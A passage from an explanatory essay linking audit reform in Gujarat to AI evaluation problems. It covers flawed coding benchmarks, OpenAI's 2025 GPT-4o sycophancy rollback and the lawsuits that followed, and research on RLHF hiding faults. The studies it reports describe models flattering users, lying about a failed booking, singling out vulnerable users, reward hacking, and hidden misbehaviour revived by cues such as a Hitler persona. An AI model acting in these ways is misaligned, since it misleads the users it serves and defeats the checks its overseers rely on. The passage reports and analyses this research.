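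The effect on pollution is also less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and if the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimated reduction in pollution falls from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping the extreme readings because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

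### Why the parts came together

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers expected some changes to fail without the others.

If the board had only raised the fee, plants would still have chosen their auditors, and lenient auditors would have earned more. If it had only assigned auditors at random, the old fee would not have covered the cost of taking samples. With random assignment and an adequate fee but no re-checks, an auditor could still have kept the fee without doing the work, or taken a side payment from the plant. Re-checks alone would have been a weak threat because a reputation for leniency would still have won clients.

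The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker because it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus for accuracy began. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also began reporting more accurately at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realized those reports could be re-checked too.

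This matters when people propose one of these measures by itself for another industry. The board that Congress rejected for credit ratings would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency for the first rating, but nobody can check an AAA rating by re-measuring the bond two weeks later. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

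### What the regulator kept

The pollution board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to agree to any change, and it did so only in 2015. Since then the board's software has assigned auditors to plants at random, for a fixed fee.

J-PAL reports that the board adopted the tested reforms, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that it still had not introduced the on-site re-checks. Officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. 3ie's account is more believable on this point because 3ie funded the study and had reason to advertise its success. A former official said the board had adopted the suggestions it thought practicable and left the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for postponing the re-checks, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors,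 may have held them back.

The board therefore dropped the part of the reform that could show whether the rest was working. Auditors no longer need to please the plants to win work, which is a gain. But an auditor who skips the sampling and writes down a figure just inside the limit now runs little more risk than before 2009. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports any later measurement of the audits' accuracy.

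The random assignment of auditors, at least, has lasted. The board was still allotting them "through randomization" in spring 2020, despite the pandemic, according to an order reprinted in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing system of outside auditors to reform. As of 2019, plants there certified their own compliance. In August 2025, twelve years after the study appeared, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their provisions on assignment, fees and conduct include no random re-checks. Two other clauses still refer to auditors assigned by a project's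 owner, so it is unclear how much choice owners will keep.

Everyone involved had believed for years that auditors report favorably on the people who pay them, but they hadn't fixed the problem. The two-year experiment gave the board a number that was hard to dispute. Hardik Shah, a senior official at the board and one of the researchers, used the results to win over the auditors and the board's directors.

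Conditions in Gujarat were unusually favorable, too. Few people were defending the old system, whereas the American accounting firms had a lucrative business to protect in 2000. The High Court had also been pressing the state over pollution for more than a decade, because citizens kept complaining. Gujarat's reform did not follow a sudden catastrophe, but the harm had been going on for years, and farmers could see it in their canal.

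### OpenAI withdraws its own benchmark

AI developers have corrected a faulty measure with even less outside pressure. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software, using real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests grade its fix. Some of those tests rejected correct answers, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. For the next eighteen months, AI companies routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models.

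OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had reached a limit. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these problems were seriously flawed. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

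That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The share among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number. The problems and their solutions are public, so they probably entered the training data unintentionally, but the effect on the score resembles that of KPMG's stolen inspection lists. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of models, has also reviewed the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

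OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the whole test. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the test was broken. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

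On that estimate, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so the flaws could raise a score as well as lower it.

OpenAI had an interest in finding tests that reject correct answers, because they make its own models look worse. But it also reported that its models had memorized answers, and it publicly withdrew its own advice. Exaggerating would have been risky, since outsiders can inspect the same public tasks.

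No one had to suffer for these corrections to happen, but the scores mattered. OpenAI uses such results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and a test that wrongly fails a model could hide a dangerous ability.

### Cheap second measurements

A faulty or contaminated test is a milder problem than a captured judge. The tests earned no fees that could bias them, they made the same mistakes every time, and any competent engineer could find those mistakes by reading the tests. Writing new problems gets around memorized answers but does little about raters whose blind spots a model has learned to exploit. Even with the milder problem, OpenAI's first replacement also turned out to be broken.

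In both Gujarat and the benchmarks, the same thing could be measured again cheaply and independently of the original judge. The economists estimated that a year of proper sampling and travel cost about 26,000 rupees a plant. At that rate, re-checking a fifth of the readings would cost around 5,000 rupees, or $100. They put the cost of the whole reform, including new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. For SWE-bench Pro, reviewing each of 286 tasks five times took 1,430 reviews, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford.

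Researchers raised the money for the re-checks in Gujarat, and the regulator did not continue them after the experiment ended, even though they cost little. OpenAI paid for its reviews because the company itself was being misled by the score. Independent measurement seems most likely to last where the people paying for it also need accurate results. It is less clear that a company needs them when its customers are happy with a flattering chatbot.

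AI may make second measurements cheaper still. OpenAI says models can now find benchmark flaws that would once have cost too much to look for. But on SWE-bench Pro, its human reviewers named weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the reviewers who relied on AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

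## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT on approval from its users, who, unlike a faulty coding test, get something out of the flattery they reward. That April the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised people so crudely that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode is the clearest example so far of a complete reform cycle in AI feedback, including pressure to relax the reforms afterwards.

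Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. OpenAI already discouraged it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models with a score that combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update combined changes that OpenAI had tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Others concerned ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data.

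Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favors the answer with the higher weighted average. If user ratings carry 10% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. Now suppose two separate changes each add 15 percentage points to that weight. With either change alone, user ratings carry 25%, and the candid answer still wins by 7.25 to 6.75. With both, they carry 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, a reversal that engineers would miss if they tested the changes one at a time.

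User ratings contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people who hear that their bad business plan is brilliant have little reason to give a thumbs-down. Laboratory experiments had already suggested that training on user feedback could teach a model to manipulate the people giving it.

### The tests that approved the update

OpenAI tested the candidate model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, so they would not have detected flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got it liked it.

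For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year. They report that the winning candidate, called HH inside the company, also made users more likely to return daily. OpenAI's product team had come to treat return visits as an important measure of success.

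OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The doubts came from expert staff who talk to each model at length before launch, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some of these testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

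OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. The choice is easy to understand, since OpenAI was weighing data from real users against a few internal testers' impressions. But the A/B test used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage to measure whether people liked the model, which was very close to what the new reward signal had trained it to achieve. The test therefore missed the same problem as the training, and the internal testers' impressions were the only independent evidence OpenAI had. The programmer Simon Willison took OpenAI's account as more proof that the AI industry runs on "vibes", but in this case the testers' impressions were right and OpenAI would have done better to trust them.

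### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished on Friday. Users complained at once and posted examples of ChatGPT calling them geniuses. It told one person who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

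Users in the A/B test had preferred the same model that other users ridiculed a few days later. This may be partly because test users saw only the compliments they received themselves, whereas people on social media could see ChatGPT giving everybody the same ones. OpenAI has not published ratings from the wider release, so it's also possible that most users went on enjoying the flattery while a vocal minority objected.

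In its first post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said it would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a second post, on May 2, it described the training changes and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

### The version that came back

The episode would make a good case for iterative correction if it had ended with the rollback. Users spotted a fault that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI removed it in under a week without a regulator, lawsuit or disaster forcing it to. The flattery during those few days probably did little lasting damage to most people.

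But the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, known internally as GG, and that Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, acknowledges that such instructions have less effect than further training.

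Altman and other executives received warnings about the March version before HH was released to the public. In March, they got a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

The Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often flattery was the cause, since some crises are inevitable among hundreds of millions of users, but they do show that the harm was not confined to the five days in April that people remember. OpenAI corrected the blatant flattery within days but seems to have taken months to correct the milder kind. It did not replace GPT-4o as the default with a model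 trained to be less sycophantic until August 7, 2025, more than four months after GG's release.

### Why milder flattery earns good ratings

Psychologists and computer scientists at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have since tested whether people prefer flattering advice and whether it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so far more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

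Much of this flattery is subtle. The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o replied that the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and criticized the park.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight exchanges. Half, chosen at random, got a model that endorsed users about as often as commercial products do. The others got one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use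 it again.

Two further experiments used imaginary conflicts and found larger effects on people's judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after reading candid advice, compared with 50% after reading flattery. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

The study has important limits, as its participants were Americans discussing fairly minor conflicts and it mostly measured what they intended to do shortly afterwards. It also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for praise. This hardly matters for training, because a company that rewards whatever users rate highly will get agreement either way.

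Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". This is a serious problem for anyone who expects users to report flattery, because people who mistake it for impartial advice will reward it instead of pressing thumbs-down. The flattery in the April update was bad enough for people to notice.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

The May 2 post contained six promises. No outside body had the power to enforce them, and some are hard to check.

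OpenAI committed to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. Cancelled launches rarely leave a public record, so launches that went ahead provide more useful evidence. In August 2026 the company replaced ChatGPT's default models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), one of the new models did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of long simulated conversations about self-harm, with the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the new model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

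That decision is more defensible than the one in April 2025. In the later trials, OpenAI checked for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction, the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the model still did better on the test than the ones ChatGPT had used in early 2026. But OpenAI again launched a model after one kind of test had raised concerns and the results from live use had been reassuring.

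OpenAI also said it would give more weight to expert testers' hands-on impressions. Only people inside the company can know whether it has, because it makes these decisions in private.

OpenAI planned an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", in which volunteers would try models before release. Launching a model without this phase would therefore not break the promise.

OpenAI's promise of better tests has the most evidence behind it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and also used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

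These reductions are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, after training the model on the same kind of score. If the grader missed subtle flattery, training would not have penalized it, and the later measurements could have missed it too.

Some outside evidence supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. An MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found an improvement. However, the Stanford team found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, where OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could degrade.

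OpenAI has continued to improve its tests in other areas. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in ordinary use, and it did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A similar estimate for sycophancy would be valuable, because small biases matter most when they affect ordinary conversations.

**Checking models against the Model Spec.** In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI now tests models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In August 2026 it published results on how well its models follow its rules for teenagers.

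The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for a default ChatGPT model, has no results on sycophancy, and neither does the one for the August update. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally. A test of emotional reliance is a poor substitute, because a model can encourage people to see their friends while also agreeing that they were right to insult them.

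OpenAI barely announced the April update, and later promised to explain future updates and their known limitations. The August 2026 report makes this kind of disclosure for an update to existing models, listing several results that got worse.

OpenAI made some vaguer commitments in its first post as well. It said it would let people choose among several default personalities, and it did. It also said it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior, but that plan was too vague to judge whether OpenAI carried it out.

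### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, describes an immediate backlash from users who found GPT-5 stiff and robotic next to GPT-4o. Some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it until February 2026.

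Reforms in auditing and credit rating came under pressure from the firms that had to obey them. Here the pressure also came from the people the reform was supposed to protect. Some of them presumably missed GPT-4o's warmth and not its flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people's judgment of their own conduct depended on whether the advice endorsed them, while varying how warm and human it sounded made no significant difference. In principle, then, a company could offer a friendly model that disagrees with its users when it should.

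In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company began making ChatGPT friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" the same month. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

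With its usage target, OpenAI was once again judging its success partly by a number that sycophancy can raise. Return visits had helped HH win in April, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people want to return. The target doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards, because people also return to a useful product, as the company points out.

### The lawsuits

Courts give OpenAI outside feedback that it can't dismiss as a matter of tone. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died that April, sued the company. By November it faced five wrongful death suits. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

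The plaintiffs mostly object to the design of GPT-4o as a whole. They allege that OpenAI built it to keep people engaged and released it in May 2024 after compressing months of safety testing into a week. None of the three deaths described here occurred while HH was in use. Raine died about two weeks before its release. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers the suit over Alice Carrier, a Montreal web developer who died in July 2025, two months after the rollback. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, blame his accidental overdose on advice ChatGPT gave him on May 31.

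These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove. Carrier had a psychiatric diagnosis and had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT since January 2024, long before the updates that Altman called sycophantic. Nelson's case is more about medical advice than praise. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company has kept strengthening its safeguards.

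Lawsuits can still uncover things that ratings can't, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages and test results that a company would not otherwise publish. But they are slow and usually begin after someone has been hurt. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, announced three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o eight months earlier.

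## Experiments on fixes that leave the failure hidden

A fix can make a failure harder to see without removing it, as the GPT-4o rollback partly did. Some researchers think RLHF tends to do this. John Wentworth made the argument in August 2022 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*.

### The executive who paid for fewer error messages

Wentworth imagines a software executive who worries about errors in the company's programs. The executive pays developers a bonus for any change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for any change that increases them. The developers fix some faults, but deleting a message is often easier than fixing a fault, so the programs gradually start to fail silently. The dashboard improves while customers get the same faults as before, and in time they probably get more, since nobody is looking for faults that no longer show up.

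He thinks RLHF gives a model the same incentive. Spelled out, his argument is roughly this:

1. Developers can correct a fault by trial and error only if someone notices it.
2. The people who judge a model's answers overlook some faults, and they tend to overlook the same kinds again and again.
3. Training on their approval removes the faults they notice and favors answers whose faults they overlook.
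4. The faults left after training are therefore mostly ones that the judges can't see.
5. Developers who rely on RLHF thus lose the evidence they need to correct those faults, and a catastrophic one could arrive without warning.

None of this requires a clever or deceptive model. Selection does the work even if the model has no idea who is judging it.

Wentworth agrees that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, and says these problems usually become public only after a disaster. To the objection that humanity has survived this so far, he answers that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. The history of auditing and aircraft certification mostly supports his point about disasters, but it doesn't settle whether AI would make the next one unsurvivable.

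The weak point in the argument is the step from hidden faults to lost evidence. Suppose a model has 100 faults and judges can see 80 of them. Training removes 70 of the visible faults and none of the invisible ones. The model now has 30 faults, a big improvement, but two thirds of them are invisible, compared with a fifth before. If each fault had its own cause, the developers have fixed 70 faults and lost no evidence about the rest. But if visible and invisible faults had the same cause, the visible ones were evidence about the invisible ones, and training has removed most of that evidence.

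### Replies to Wentworth

One reader called the argument structurally invalid because Wentworth sorts the future into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The reader thought iteration works to varying degrees, and people survive if it works well enough. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still determine whether people survive unless the problem is very hard.

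Wentworth answered that companies will do this kind of iteration anyway, training away the failures that customers and engineers report, so alignment researchers add little by working on RLHF. The reader replied that there are in-between cases where RLHF works only because people studied it beforehand, or where seeing it fail early leads them to something better. Wentworth thought such cases were too rare to matter and that iteration was almost certain to fail to align AGI. The reader found this confidence odd, since Wentworth supported it with a long passage by Paul Christiano, who is much less pessimistic.

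The reader's argument is stronger. Wentworth defends his near-certainty with analogies, which can't show how much RLHF hides compared with how much it fixes. But the two were mostly arguing about how researchers should spend their time, and the reader never denied that RLHF hides some problems.

Another commenter pointed out that technical fields usually advance by iteration, and that researchers can often restate a seemingly untestable problem in a testable form. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main approaches, and gave it as the main reason to value interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

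### Human judges who approved more wrong answers

For some time, the most direct evidence for Wentworth's claim came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The rewards were stand-ins for human judgment. For the stories, they came from reward models trained on people's ratings or preferences. For the programs, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

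The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after RLHF, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers had ten. RLHF raised the share of answers that the judges approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that were correct.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
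|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers judging the answers spent slightly longer on the trained model's, 558 seconds on average against 540. But they found its more tangled code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

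Other researchers often cited the study as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough to answer the questions. The reward model was not given the story. The trained model had learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time and then argue for it.

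Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model that could reason before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full story. The model's accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%), and they no longer saw any sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, unlike in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the right answers, but it can't be the whole explanation for the reward hacking, as they claim in their summary.

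The critics reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The programming result is better supported. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They also said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real people often lack the time to check a long document. This is reasonable to simulate, but the 2024 paper did not mention doing so and described the method as standard practice.

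The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if the training signal can't distinguish right from wrong. RLHF doesn't always do this, and the problem probably matters little for questions that raters can check. But people increasingly want AI to do work they can't easily check, and a judge who never saw the story is a fair stand-in for people evaluating that work.

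### Two fixes for a manipulative chatbot

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, does not dispute the general worry. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown how a model could learn to manipulate its users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with the usual safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

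In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to mark the chatbot down if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The researchers then reran the drugs-and-theft setting with only 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these vulnerable users from details about their character, and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. Even if every conversation with a vulnerable user went wrong, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures. Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't involve such users, showed no difference between this chatbot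 and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix, one of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total. The model's harmful encouragement barely declined, but its scores on some of the published tests improved, so the developer would have had more confidence in it.

They also had another model screen the conversations and throw out the harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The screening removed the failure it could detect but not the cause, which was that users disliked hearing about errors.

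All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behavior. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also made their gullibility obvious, although the chatbot still found its targets without that hint. Paid raters are harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. That confirmed the general danger of training on users' ratings, but not the finding that a model will single out vulnerable people.

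### Anthropic's two remedies for reward hacking

The models in these 2024 studies were small, and the researchers had set up the training themselves. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that used the company's production methods for reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's main results and tests similar remedies.

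Both groups were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported it earlier in 2025, after a model they trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid's team found that learning to reward hack could have a similar effect.

Anthropic's researchers tried ordinary RLHF safety training on the models that had learned to cheat. The misbehavior disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models carried out tasks as agents. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so the models behaved well in the setting where Anthropic had corrected them. Similarly, KPMG did good audit work on the files it expected inspectors to open.

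In the other remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add a line to the training instructions saying that the misconduct is allowed, for example that the model may exploit flaws in its coding tests. MacDiarmid's team suggest that this permission breaks a link, learned from ordinary text, between cheating and being a bad character in general. Inoculation prompting cut the broader misbehavior by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models.

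That is far better than chat training achieved on agentic tasks, but some misbehavior remained. Anthropic's researchers also measured the misbehavior without the special line in the instructions, so the figures don't show what the model does when something in its input resembles that line.

### Questions that resemble the training data

Dubiński and colleagues looked for this kind of reminder. They trained OpenAI models on bad examples, applied a remedy, and asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Then they repeated the questions with a cue from the bad examples. For instance, after training a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with sound recipes for other dishes, they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

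| Bad examples and remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes (20%) mixed with sound recipes (80%) | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with normal chat (80%) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 normal chat examples | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

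Diluting the bad examples hid the problem most. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost normal until the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code. Later training on normal chat worked much better and removed most of the misbehavior, although the remaining rate of 0.41% was still above the original model's zero. When the researchers trained GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1 on the code for teaching, the cue had almost no effect.

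Inoculation prompting gave the most worrying result. The researchers mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as the 90 answers. The researchers then added the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten attempts when they tested the model without the line, but the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time the line was put back. On some models, similar instructions also brought out the persona, as did one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

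Dubiński and colleagues give reasons to expect Anthropic's version to work better. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, whereas most of these experiments used examples written by other models. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, putting the training line back produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training, and including such reasoning cut the rate for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 3.1%. Cheating on a coding test is probably also less closely associated with villainy than impersonating Hitler is.

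These differences reduced the hidden misbehavior but did not eliminate it. Learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. In a small 2026 experiment on a model trained to give risky financial advice, Joseph Bejjani found that the training lines that best suppressed the misbehavior were also the best at bringing it back. Together, these experiments show that inoculation prompting can leave a fault that reappears when triggered. They all used small amounts of supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, so they can't establish how often this happens in Claude.

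### Repairing the cause or training away the symptom

Developers repair the cause of a failure when they change whatever rewarded it. They train away the symptom when they teach good behavior in the places they check but leave the reward, or what the model has already learned from it, unchanged.

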